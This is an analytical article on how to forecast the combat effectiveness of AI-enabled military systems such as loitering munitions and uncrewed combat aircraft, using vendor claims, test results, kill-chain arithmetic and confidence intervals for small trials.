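# Forecasting the Battlefield Effectiveness of Military AI Systems Before They Are Used in War

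## What is being forecast, and what evidence exists before a war

A forecast of battlefield effectiveness is an estimate of how well a weapon or piece of military software will perform in combat, made before it has been used there. Armed forces have always needed such estimates, since they buy most of their equipment in peacetime. Forecasting is harder for drones, aircraft and targeting software that depend on artificial intelligence (AI), because governments now order them in quantity while engineers are still testing them, and few comparable systems have been used in combat.

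On 25 February 2026, for example, the budget committee of Germany's parliament approved a €268 million contract with each of two startups, Helsing and Stark Defence. The companies will supply loitering munitions, which are drones that fly to an area, search or wait there for a target, and destroy themselves when they hit it. Options could add €1 billion to each contract if the weapons prove technologically mature and lawmakers agree, according to C4ISRNET's *Once reluctant, Germany goes big on one-way attack drones* (2026). The drones will go to a German brigade in Lithuania meant to deter Russia. DW's *Budget panel approves drone deal for Lithuania brigade* (2026) reports that the committee capped the whole scheme well below what the Defence Ministry had wanted.

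In June the U.S. Air Force awarded production contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. It wants more than 150 by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. Its announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, also presents the aircraft as a deterrent that will show adversaries the futility of challenging American airpower. A rival government has to decide how far to believe this claim, with no more combat evidence than the Air Force has.

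### What makes a system AI-enabled

An AI-enabled military system is a weapon, vehicle or software tool that uses machine learning to help find, choose, track or attack targets, or to help with planning. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs American operational testing of these systems, defines them more broadly to include any software, hardware or tool that runs even partly on AI.

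The narrower meaning suits forecasting because machine learning creates the unfamiliar testing problems. In "procedural" AI, a programmer writes each rule by hand, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) considers ordinary software testing adequate for it. In machine learning, developers run a model on many examples, correcting its wrong outputs, until it has learned a procedure of its own. A computer-vision model may contain hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers that generally have no plain interpretation, so nobody can tell by inspecting them what the model will do with an unfamiliar image.

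Machine learning is only one part of any of these systems, and the other parts can fail too. In a loitering munition with onboard target recognition, a vision model picks out a vehicle or gun in the camera image and keeps the drone aimed at it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) calls this "last mile targeting". It matters most when the drone has lost its radio link to the operator. The airframe, motor, battery, fuze, warhead and radio are ordinary engineering, and if the fuze is a dud, the attack fails even when the model has tracked the target perfectly.

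Targeting decision-support software proposes targets or courses of action to a human staff. Armed forces have used decision-support software since the 1970s. Early systems used elaborate handwritten decision trees, and developers have since moved towards training on data. Palantir's MetaConstellation, one of the cases that Wood and colleagues describe, combines both approaches. Vision models detect and track vehicles and structures in imagery, and language-processing models search text for the whereabouts and intentions of hostile forces. Palantir claims that the product can also alert users automatically under rules they set. All of this depends on databases, network links and sensor feeds, and a feed that arrives six hours late will spoil a target list even if the models are good.

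Autonomous aircraft and vehicles contain the most software, and outsiders know least about how it works. The Air Force buys the CCA airframe separately from its "mission autonomy", the software that carries out the mission in flight. Because much of military design is secret, it is hard to establish how much of a given package comes from training and how much from hand-written rules. The clearest failure so far seems to have had an entirely conventional cause, an error in a calculation that aircraft designers had to get right long before neural networks existed. A YFQ-42A, the CCA prototype that General Atomics builds, crashed shortly after takeoff on 6 April 2026, and the company blamed an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and center of gravity (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026).

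### Four meanings of "effective"

Calling a military system effective may mean that a component works, that the weapon hits its target, that the unit using it completes its mission, or that the side that has it does better in the campaign. What counts as success at each of these levels depends on the system.

| | Loitering munition | Targeting software | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component works | The vision model labels vehicles correctly in test images | The model labels objects correctly in archived satellite pictures | The flight software holds formation |
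| Weapon hits | The drone strikes the vehicle and the warhead goes off | The proposed target is real, and still there when the shell lands | The aircraft's missile destroys an enemy aircraft |
| Unit completes its mission | A company stops an armoured column | A headquarters destroys rocket launchers faster than they can relocate | Crewed and uncrewed aircraft together keep bombers away from a base |
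| Campaign goes better | The enemy offensive stalls | Rocket fire on the front drops for weeks | One side controls the air at a cost it can bear |

Component figures are the easiest to produce and to misread. The Department of Defense's manual defines a model's accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions over a specific dataset, and its precision as the share of its positive identifications that are right. The two can differ widely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model sorts through 2,000 vehicles, of which 20 are rocket launchers. It finds 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags 99 of the other 1,980. It has classified 1,900 vehicles correctly, so its accuracy is 95 percent, but only 19 of the 118 vehicles it flagged, about one in six, are launchers. A staff that fired at all 118 would waste most of its ammunition, and some of the other vehicles might be civilian. In a munition, recognition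 is also only one step in the kill chain, the sequence from launch to destroyed target, and the weapon fails if any step fails.

A unit whose weapons hit their targets may still fail its mission because it runs out of munitions, takes too long to launch them, or destroys trucks when its orders were to stop tanks. Conversely, a munition that misses half the time may serve a unit well if it is cheap and plentiful. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) defines operational effectiveness as the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its required missions in the face of enemy interference. Reliability, maintenance, training and supply come under a separate heading, operational suitability.

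Successful missions do not guarantee a better campaign outcome. The enemy may shift its attack to a sector without the new weapon, or change its methods within weeks. The buyer may own too few of the weapons to affect the outcome. No test range can reproduce a campaign, so campaign forecasts have to rely on models, past wars and judgement.

People who work on testing know about the gap between levels. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of modules and systems "may not correlate directly to operational performance". Sales language can easily obscure this gap. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026), a vice president of Anduril, the other CCA manufacturer, says its aircraft has a longer combat radius than current crewed fighters and enough payload "to make a real impact on the battlefield".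 A few flights could settle the claim about radius, but the claim about the battlefield concerns missions and campaigns, and the aircraft's range and payload cannot establish it.

### Evidence available before combat

Company demonstrations usually come first, and the public is most likely to see them. The company has a large say in the conditions and in what it publishes. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in a November 2026 demonstration, Shield AI's software flew Collaborative Combat Aircraft in formation and used tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. Such a flight proves that the software can do this at least once, but outsiders can't calculate a success rate unless the company also discloses its failed attempts.

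Developmental tests check whether a system meets its engineering specification and the terms of its contract. Government test centres and program offices run them, often with the contractor, and they cover components, subsystems and the integration of hardware and software. The CCA prototypes first carried inert air-to-air missiles, a standard way to check that an aircraft can bear the load safely. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December that a YFQ-42A had then fired a real AIM-120 missile from its internal bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The test is good evidence that the missile leaves the bay cleanly, but weak evidence about whether it would hit a fighter whose pilot is trying to survive, because there was no physical aircraft to hit.

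In operational tests, ordinary troops use the system under conditions meant to resemble combat. In the United States, each service has an operational test agency that is independent of the program and reports directly to the service chief. A Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the larger programs and reports on them separately. The Department of Defense's instruction requires trained operators, realistic threats, and a system representative of the production version. The Air Force will choose the CCA's main supplier of mission autonomy by summer 2027, a year after ordering the airframes, so a full operational test of the airframe and its chosen software together cannot have informed the order. To limit its risk, the Air Force will pay a software vendor's full licence fee only if the product delivers combat capability that operators find useful.

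Traditionally, a weapon had to pass developmental tests before moving on to operational tests, and it went back a stage if it failed. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), concludes that this clean division does not work for AI, because models will certainly meet conditions absent from their training data and developers will have to retrain them after fielding. Troops may therefore soon be using a different version of a model from the one described in its test report.

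For some systems, an analyst may find no operational test. The National Academies committee found few examples of AI in major Air Force programs, and those, such as the image-analysis effort Project Maven, had been added after the programs were fielded and outside the traditional acquisition process. The American rules also have gaps. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual does not apply to generative AI, which drafts briefings in some decision-support software, or to reinforcement learning, a method of training systems to make sequences of choices in a changing and perhaps hostile environment, such as air combat. The department plans to extend the manual to both once test procedures for them have matured.

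Unlike tests of a single system, exercises include other units. Armed forces hold them mainly for training, but American policy directs testers to use the data where it is suitable. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, described plans for CCA drones to join Exercise Emerald Flag, where the Air Force could see how they work with crewed aircraft. An exercise can reveal that two radios are incompatible or that pilots ignore a drone's reports. However, the opposing force fires no live weapons at the participants and follows the organisers' rules.

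Manufacturers, test agencies and military analysts use simulations to run thousands of engagements that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. The results depend on what the modellers assume about the weapon and the enemy. If the modellers took the hit rate from the manufacturer's brochure, the simulation adds no evidence about that rate.

Intelligence agencies supply the remaining kind of evidence, which concerns the opponent. A buyer needs it to judge what jammers, decoys and air defences the system will face, and American policy requires testers to plan with the latest intelligence. A state assessing a rival's weapon is in a worse position because it may have little evidence beyond intelligence, such as intercepted test data, satellite pictures of a range, export brochures and parade footage. Much of this material shows what the rival owns, but very little of it helps in judging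 how well the rival's troops can use it.

### Readiness levels

Officials often summarize this evidence as a technology readiness level, a number from 1 to 9 that rates how mature a technology is. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. At level 6, a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, such as a realistic simulation, and at level 7 it has worked in an operational environment, such as an aircraft in flight. At level 8, the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has been proven in successful missions.

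NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* reserves level 9 for spacecraft products that have operated successfully in an actual mission. A weapon's mission is combat, so by that standard no weapon can reach level 9 in peacetime. The Pentagon's definition, reproduced in the *TRA Guide* from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, is looser and accepts mission conditions "such as those encountered in operational test and evaluations". An American weapon can therefore be rated level 9 without having been used in combat, and an analyst who finds that rating in a brochure should check which definition was used.

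Even an honest technology readiness level of 9 shows that a system is mature, not how large its effect will be. A munition can work in war exactly as its designers intended and still destroy few targets. The German condition that the drones prove technologically mature has the same limit, because a weapon could meet it without any evidence of how many vehicles a brigade in Lithuania would destroy with its stock.

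### From claim to forecast

An analyst can best judge a claim about an untried system in steps, with each step building on the one before. The first is to rewrite the claim so that a count of successes and attempts could prove it wrong, which also settles which level of effectiveness the claim is about. The analyst then checks how many trials were run, what success rates the results are consistent with, and how closely the conditions resembled combat. Even realistic trials tend to differ from war, so the next step is to look at how earlier guided weapons performed in combat compared with their peacetime estimates, and at how AI-enabled systems have performed in war so far. Last, the analyst considers how the enemy might respond, because a success rate from the first month of a war may not last into the sixth.

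Only then does it make sense to ask how the weapon would affect a battle and the balance between two forces, which depends on their organisation and doctrine as well as their equipment. Finally, the analyst states the forecast as probabilities with dates, so that it can be checked against later events, and revises it as new evidence comes in.

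## Turning a vendor's or a state's claim into something that can be measured

Few public claims about AI-enabled weapons include the number of attempts and successes, or describe the conditions well enough for an outsider to recreate them. Phrases that sound like test results, such as "combat-proven", "autonomous" and "90 percent accurate", could all be true of a weapon that rarely destroys anything.

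### What a complete claim contains

The analyst first names the task, then fills in six more details. If the seller has left one out, the analyst enters "unknown" instead of assuming a favorable value, because sellers seldom omit details that flatter the product.

| Detail | What its absence often hides |
|---|---|
| Task | The figure is for an easier job, such as labelling a photograph, when the buyer needs a destroyed vehicle |
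| Attempts counted | The seller dropped failed launches, lost drones or missions that crews called off |
| Opponent | Nobody moved, hid, set out decoys or shot back |
| Weather and jamming | The trial took place on a clear day with every radio link working |
| Operators | The manufacturer's own engineers flew the system |
| Software version | The figure comes from an older version, or from the best runs of several |
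| Date | The enemy has changed its defences since |

Some gaps in a vendor's claims have innocent causes. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reported that most commercial firms could not get onto test ranges with the conditions they might face in the field. When a young company calls a drone "tested" without mentioning jamming, it is safer to assume that the drone was not tested against jamming.

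A complete version of "90 percent accurate" might read like this, with invented numbers. In March 2026, newly trained army crews launched 50 munitions running software version 4.1 at moving armoured vehicles in daylight, while another unit jammed satellite navigation. Eighteen of the munitions destroyed their target, a hit rate of 36 percent counting every launch.

"Combat-proven" has no agreed meaning, and a company could use the phrase after a single flight over a front line. The analyst needs to know how many of the weapons were fired, how many targets they destroyed, who counted them, and whether the version on sale is the one that fought. Sellers often give a total without the number of attempts. Palmer Luckey, who founded Anduril, said in March 2025 that its Altius drones had "taken out hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets", according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm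 Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. A few hits on ships or air-defence systems could add up to that sum, so the statement is consistent with either a high hit rate or a very low one.

To measure a claim that a system is "autonomous", an analyst has to know which steps the machine performs without a person: flying the route, searching, recognising a target, choosing among several, or deciding to attack. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) reported that the company emphasised the "semiautonomous" piloting of its CCA prototype. The word describes how the jet flies, not who would pick the targets. One useful measure of autonomy is how often a human has to step in. According to Reuters' *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, the P60 vehicle that the Chinese state arms maker Norinco unveiled in February 2025 was supposed to carry out combat support autonomously at 50 kilometres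 per hour. To test this, an analyst would also need to know the type of terrain and the average distance the vehicle covers before a human takes over.

### The kill chain as a calculation

The choice of which attempts to count matters most for a weapon with a long kill chain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 percent of loitering munitions launch properly. Of those, 80 percent keep their radio link long enough to reach the target area, and 70 percent of the ones that arrive find a target. Then 80 percent of those track it all the way to impact, and in 90 percent of these last cases the fuze and warhead work and destroy it. Each figure applies only to munitions that survived the stage before, so the overall chance of success is their product:

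0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.36

Out of 100 attempted launches, about 36 destroy a target. The company can report very different hit rates from those 36 successes, depending on the stage at which it starts counting attempts.

| Munitions counted as attempts | Number | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempted launches | 100 | 36% |
| Those that launched properly | 90 | 40% |
| Those that also kept their link | 72 | 50% |
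| Those that also found a target | 50 | 72% |
| Those that also tracked it to impact | 40 | 90% |

A company can therefore truthfully print "90 percent" in its brochure. A commander who took that as the overall success rate would plan on about one munition per target, when the true average is nearly three. Five munitions would have about a 90 percent chance of destroying a target if their failures were unrelated, but a single jammer might defeat all five. If jamming cut the link stage's success rate from 0.8 to 0.3 and changed nothing else, the overall rate would fall from about 0.37 to about 0.14.

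The calculation also shows how much a better model can add. Raising the tracking stage's success rate from 0.8 to 0.95 would be a large improvement in machine vision, but it would raise the overall rate only from 0.36 to 0.43. The multiplication is valid only if all the stage figures come from the same conditions. If a company measured launches on a calm range and tracking in a simulator, multiplying those figures would not give the success rate for any real situation.

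### Anduril's drones and the company's answer

Outsiders rarely see a company's failed trials. Anduril is an exception because journalists obtained an Air Force test summary and a Navy follow-up report. The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* appeared on 27 November 2025, and Reuters published its own investigation the next day.

The Air Force summary was about Altius, a small winged drone that can watch an area or carry a warhead. Anduril has described it as battle-ready. That November, a military aircraft released one over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to test whether it could fly and conduct surveillance, and it nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled to earth in a separate test soon afterwards. On the day of the first test, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million.

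The Navy report concerned an exercise in May 2025 with 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. As the Navy tried to launch them, the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to the Journal article quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. They became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews were still towing them ashore at nine the next morning. Four sailors warned in writing of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration immediately. They also complained that the company's representatives had misguided the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of idled boats at more than a dozen, while Anduril said there were several.

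Two of Anduril's drone models had by then faced Russian jamming. The company sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that Anduril had misjudged how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt their flight plans. About 100 Altius drones followed in 2023. They lost communication and failed to hit targets, and Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using them in 2024, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, which draws on the Journal's reporting.

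Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, called the incidents "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. She said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments, but gave no results for them. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* summarises the company's longer answer on its blog, parts of which are specific enough to check. Engineers found that a software fault was making an Altius launch tube recoil dangerously, fixed it, and flew the drone two days later. They also fixed a fault that had sent a Ghost X, the successor to the Ghost, spinning out of control during an exercise in Germany. The company conceded that electronic warfare early in the war had left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent.

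The numbers missing are those in the checklist: how many Altius drones have been launched, how many crashed, and how many hit a target in Ukraine. Flight hours are a poor substitute. A drone that dives into the ground on release adds only a minute or so to the total, so even a long run of failed launches would barely show. Militarnyi gives one Altius model an endurance of up to four hours and a heavier one 75 minutes of loitering, so 2,000 hours might mean 500 flights or 1,600, even if every flight lasted the maximum time. The word "isolated" is also hard to judge without the number of launches. Two crashes in several hundred Altius flights would be a rate below one percent, but two in a handful of releases from aircraft would be alarming. The thousands of tests a year that the company mentions on its blog cover all its products, so they don't show how many involved Altius.

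According to the blog, an Army brigade with Ghost X "performed 300 percent more effectively against the opposing force" than units without it. Anduril may be counting targets found, simulated kills or something else, and the other units may have differed in training or mission. Nobody could repeat the comparison without those details.

Shield AI, the company behind November's formation flight, has answered criticism in a similar way, pointing to 18,000 flight hours since 2019 for its V-BAT drone. *Drone crashes and severed fingers* (Jeans, June 2026) reported that crashes in testing or training had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in the company's own fleet within 18 months. Shield AI replied that its customers had had only 10 "operational mishaps" since early 2025, a count that excludes its own fleet. A former product manager also alleges that the company told the Greek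 military a V-BAT was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it. Shield AI says his claims lack merit.

Frequent failure in testing can nevertheless be a sign of good engineering. A developer who flies early versions hard finds faults while they are easy to fix, whereas a record without failures may only mean that the tests were easy. Hart argues in *Yes Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build* that testing to failure helped America build better weapons than the Soviet Union, and faster, during the Cold War. Hart has written a book with Palantir's chief technology officer, so this is a view from inside the industry. Established contractors crash prototypes too, as General Atomics did in April. Delay also has drawbacks. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, says in *Inside Anduril* (Garfinkle, 2026) that customers almost always take a product as it is when he offers them the choice of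 waiting another year.

This defence is convincing for the Eglin crashes alone, and an analyst should not mark a company down much for a few failures on a range. It doesn't cover the SBU's drones, which failed in a war. It is also hard to reconcile with the word "battle-ready", since a company can't fairly count its successful flights as proof while dismissing the failed ones as experiments. If fast iteration is working, failures per launch should fall from one version to the next, and a company with the data could publish those rates.

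Schimpf has since conceded part of the criticism. He told Garfinkle that Altius had not matched Ukraine's needs, because Anduril designed it for launch from aircraft and Ukraine did better with cheap, land-based drones that it could mass-produce. This illustrates why the task comes first in the checklist, though the drone that nosedived at Eglin was being launched from an aircraft. Anduril says that Ukraine still uses Altius, and Britain's Defence Ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with a batch that Britain had arranged in 2025. Both statements can be true despite the SBU's decision, since the SBU and the navy have different targets.

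The company now claims more. Militarnyi's *In the U.S., a Black Hawk Helicopter Deployed a Swarm* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a Black Hawk helicopter launched a group of Altius-700 drones that detected and engaged targets autonomously. Before giving the claim much weight, an analyst would want to know how many drones failed after release, how large an area they searched, and whether the area contained decoys or civilian vehicles.

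### Why states exaggerate, and why they hide strength

Governments have more reasons than companies to mislead, whether by overstating or understating what a weapon can do. A weapon that doesn't work may still deter a rival who believes in it. Officials also want to sell weapons abroad and impress the public at home, and arms makers want contracts from their own ministries, which may end up believing the makers' figures. Overstatement can also lead a rival to waste money. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the United States made the Soviet Union doubt its own capabilities and waste resources by revealing the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft. Those aircraft were real, but a convincing fake could have the same effect for a while.

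A state that reveals a weapon gives its enemies time to prepare. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* describes a trade-off between the political advantage of showing a secret capability and the wartime advantage of keeping it hidden. It concludes that states are more likely to show a capability if they could duplicate it and if they doubt that the adversary could counter it. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* treats the choice of what to show, and when, as a tool of long-term competition.

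Software makes both kinds of deception easier. Satellites can photograph aircraft on a runway but not a recognition model, and an update can change what a drone can do without changing how it looks. A state whose model works well has good reason to hide which vehicles it recognises, since an enemy who knew could design decoys and camouflage against it. Whether a state boasts about a system or stays silent is therefore weak evidence of how well the system works.

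Outsiders have used videos of operators' screens to test a claim about Russia's Lancet-3 loitering munition, which its makers advertised as able to identify and attack targets by itself. From autumn 2023, the videos often included a box that followed the target and the words "target locked". In February 2024 the journalist David Hambling noticed that both were missing from about two weeks of new videos, and concluded that Russia had withdrawn software it had released too early. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* reports that three specialists found his conclusion plausible and probably right. One of them, Alexander Kott, formerly chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, doubted that independent confirmation could exist. The box might only have highlighted the target for a human operator, in which case the drones had never guided themselves. Another specialist, Stacie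 Pettyjohn of CNAS, said that Russian industry often makes "pretty outlandish claims" and that its weapons do much less in practice. This evidence covers one version of the weapon in early 2024, and Russian engineers have had almost three years since then to improve it.

China's claims are more recent and have had no such test. On 20 January 2026 state television said that one soldier could control more than 200 drones in a trial by the National University of Defense Technology. *PLA Watch* (Morris, Gao and Cheng 2026) notes that the swarm relied on data links and that its algorithms assigned tasks and switched drones between reconnaissance, diversion and strike. The state electronics group CETC has also claimed that one person can control 96 drones. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford 2026) quotes CETC engineers saying on state television that the drones can finish their mission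 together "even with zero signal".

"Control" in the first claim could mean anything from directing each attack to pressing a launch button. "Zero signal" in the second could mean that the drones had lost satellite navigation, their link to the operator, or their links to one another. Flying on without an operator is a modest achievement if the drones follow a route loaded before takeoff, but coordinating without any communication would be remarkable. Neither claim includes the number of drones that reached a target or the number of trials before the televised one. Hosford thinks that similar claims from China's civilian drone industry lend CETC's some credibility. They do make it more likely that the technology is within reach, but they are also unverified and often come from firms hoping to make sales.

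### What outsiders can check

Orders are harder to fake than broadcasts because they cost money, but their stages are easy to confuse. A tender shows that an army wants a system, a contract shows that it has agreed to pay for it, and a delivery shows that it owns it. In November 2024 the Chinese military issued a tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, but Reuters could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled it. An army that buys only twenty of a weapon is probably still experimenting. If it buys twenty thousand, it has either decided that the weapon works or given in to political pressure.

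A repeat order is most informative when the buyer has used the weapon in combat and is spending its own money. The Altius purchases did not meet both conditions. The $50 million American order came on the day of the demonstration at Eglin, so it can hardly have been a response to the result, and a British-led international fund paid for the 2025 batch for Ukraine. Ukraine's overall choices are better evidence. A deputy prime minister said in November 2024 that 96 percent of the million drones sent to the front that year were Ukrainian-made. Price and availability explain part of that figure, so it is not a direct comparison of hit rates.

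Footage needs care because whoever publishes it has usually chosen the successes. DW fact-checked a 48-second clip that social media users shared as proof of Chinese shooting drills with humanoid robots. Hambling got around the selection problem by comparing many Lancet videos over time and looking for a change that the publishers had no obvious reason to stage. Footage from someone at the scene can also avoid this selection, as when a bystander's video of the spinning Ghost X appeared on an Instagram account run by an Army veteran.

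Examiners can learn from wreckage what hardware a system carried. If a downed drone has no processor able to run a vision model, it did not recognise targets by itself, whatever its maker advertised. If it has one, the designers at least intended onboard recognition, but examiners may be unable to tell whether the software worked or whether the crew had switched it on.

Export customers test weapons in circumstances that the maker does not control, and some talk more freely about the results than the maker's own army does. But they may also be less skilled at using the weapons. Venezuela had Russian air defences and Chinese radar technology, yet American operations appeared to leave it unable to detect or deter US aircraft. Morris and colleagues report that some analysts blame integration, readiness and execution more than the equipment itself. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst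 would need evidence from a better-trained customer that had used the same radars against a comparable attack.

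## How much a small number of test shots can prove

Even a claim that fills in every line of the checklist may rest on fewer than twenty shots, and luck strongly affects a count that small. The HX-2, a 12-kilogram loitering munition from the Munich startup Helsing, is a good example because three separate counts of its hits are public. It is also one of the two munitions that Germany ordered in February 2026.

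The HX-2 drone hit its target in all 17 launches in a secret German trial at Munster in October 2025, according to Kohanets and Frolova's *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*. At the Ukrainian front it hit in only five of 14 cases, according to a Ukrainian document that the newspaper Welt described in January 2026 (summarised in Militarnyi's *WELT*). When the U.S. Army tried the drone in Lithuania in spring 2026, 17 drones produced 15 successful engagements and two near-misses, according to Axios figures cited in Litnarovych's *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania* (2026).

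The three hit rates are 100, 36 and 88 percent. An analyst needs to know how far each could be from the drone's true rate, and whether luck could explain the difference between the results in Munster and Ukraine.

### The range of true rates behind a result

The true hit rate is the share of shots that would hit if the same drones and crews fired an unlimited number of times under the same conditions. Nobody can observe it directly, and the rate measured in a short trial can be far from it. A weapon with a true hit rate of 70 percent will score ten hits in about one out of 35 ten-shot trials.

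If each shot has the same chance *p* of hitting, and no shot affects another, the chance of exactly *k* hits in *n* shots is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* shots are the hits. For an unbroken run of 17 hits this shrinks to *p* multiplied by itself 17 times. A 90 percent weapon would manage such a run in about one trial in six, an 80 percent weapon in one in 44, and a 70 percent weapon in one in 430.

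To find a confidence interval, the analyst reverses this calculation and rules out every true rate that would make the observed result very unlikely. The usual 95 percent interval excludes a rate if it gives less than a 2.5 percent chance of a result at least as good as the one observed, or less than a 2.5 percent chance of one at least as bad. With 17 hits out of 17, the lower limit is the rate *p* at which *p*¹⁷ equals 0.025, which is about 80 percent. The upper limit is 100 percent.

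Five hits in 14 attempts in Ukraine give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 13 to 65 percent for the weapon's true hit rate. At a true rate of 65 percent, the chance of five or fewer hits is 2.5 percent, and at 13 percent, the chance of five or more is also 2.5 percent. A rate of 50 percent is within the interval because a weapon with that rate would score five or fewer hits about 21 percent of the time.

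| Trial | Hits / attempts | Hit rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munster, October 2025 | 17 / 17 | 100% | 80–100% |
| Ukrainian front, document reported January 2026 | 5 / 14 | 36% | 13–65% |
| Lithuania, spring 2026 | 15 / 17 | 88% | 64–99% |

Statisticians call this the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval, and standard statistics packages compute it. Over many tests, 95 percent intervals computed this way will contain the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, provided that the shots in each test are independent and have the same chance of success.

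If a weapon has no failures in a test, the upper limit on its failure rate can be estimated by hand. If it fails with probability *f*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5 percent and solving gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 17 hits in 17 shots, the true failure rate could still be about 3/17, or 18 percent. The exact answer is 16 percent, and the table gives 20 percent because its cut-off is 2.5 percent instead of 5. It takes about 30 straight hits to show that a weapon fails less than one time in ten, and about 300 to show that it fails less than one time in a hundred.

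In December 2025 Germany's top soldier, General Carsten Breuer, put the chance of destroying a target above 90 percent for both the HX-2 and its rival, the Virtus from Stark Defence. The Munster run is compatible with that figure but too short to establish it. The Virtus results are harder to reconcile with it, because the weapon missed in all four of its attempts in trials with British and German forces that October, according to DroneXL (2025). Four misses are compatible with a true hit rate as high as 60 percent. A weapon that hits nine times in ten would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing four times in a row, so Breuer was probably relying on other shots, or on a version that Stark had since repaired.

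### Could luck explain the gap?

Fisher's exact test answers this directly. Munster and the front together make 31 attempts, with 22 hits and nine misses. Suppose that the drone was equally good in both places and the nine misses fell at random among the 31 attempts. The chance that all nine would land among the 14 Ukrainian ones is

14/31 × 13/30 × 12/29 × … × 6/23 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. The same test gives about one in 150 for a gap as large as the one between Lithuania and Ukraine. Munster and Lithuania do not differ in any way that needs explaining, since luck would produce a gap of two hits or more about half the time.

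The one-in-10,000 figure assumes that the shots were independent, and in war they rarely are. A faulty batch of catapults or an evening of heavy jamming can ruin several missions at once. Suppose, hypothetically, that crews flew the 14 missions over two days, seven each day, and that results from the same day had a correlation of 0.3. Statisticians would then divide the sample size by 1 + (7 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.8, leaving the equivalent of five independent shots. If the Munster shots were grouped in the same way, they would be equivalent to about six. Luck would produce a gap as large as six hits out of six against two out of five about 6 percent of the time. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, but a much more plausible one than the result of Fisher's test implies.

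Helsing objected to the Ukrainian count. In a POLITICO report republished as ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), the company said that only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s had flown at the front, too few for reliable conclusions. The objection is fair if the question is whether the true hit rate was 20 percent or 60 percent, but much weaker if the question is whether the drone performed at the front as it had at Munster. If the shots were independent, a weapon with a 90 percent hit rate would score five or fewer hits in 14 shots less than once in 100,000 trials, and even one with a 70 percent hit rate would do so only about once in 120. Helsing also cites its test-range results without the same warning, though the Munster trial had only three more shots.

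### Different drones, crews and targets

Even if luck is ruled out, any other difference between the trials could have caused the gap in hit rates. Conditions at the front, such as jamming, usually lower hit rates, but the drones, the crews and the rules for counting a hit also differed or may have differed.

The Munster figure comes from a leak. IMI (2026), a German research group critical of the arms trade, quotes the Süddeutsche Zeitung as reporting that the drones flew without live warheads because the trial focused on accuracy, software and training future operators. The trial could therefore measure how often the drones hit their targets, but not how often they destroyed them. The newspaper also noted that Bild's account of the trial flattered Helsing, whose head of marketing and communications had once been Bild's editor-in-chief.

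Reports disagree about how many hits the HX-2 scored in the German session. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Financial Times, gives five. Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)* cites the same newspaper for 17 hits in the German session and five in a British trial, so the lower number is probably a mix-up. The difference matters because five hits out of five would give a confidence interval of 48 to 100 percent, and Fisher's test would put the chance of a gap like the one with Ukraine at about 3 percent if the true hit rates were the same.

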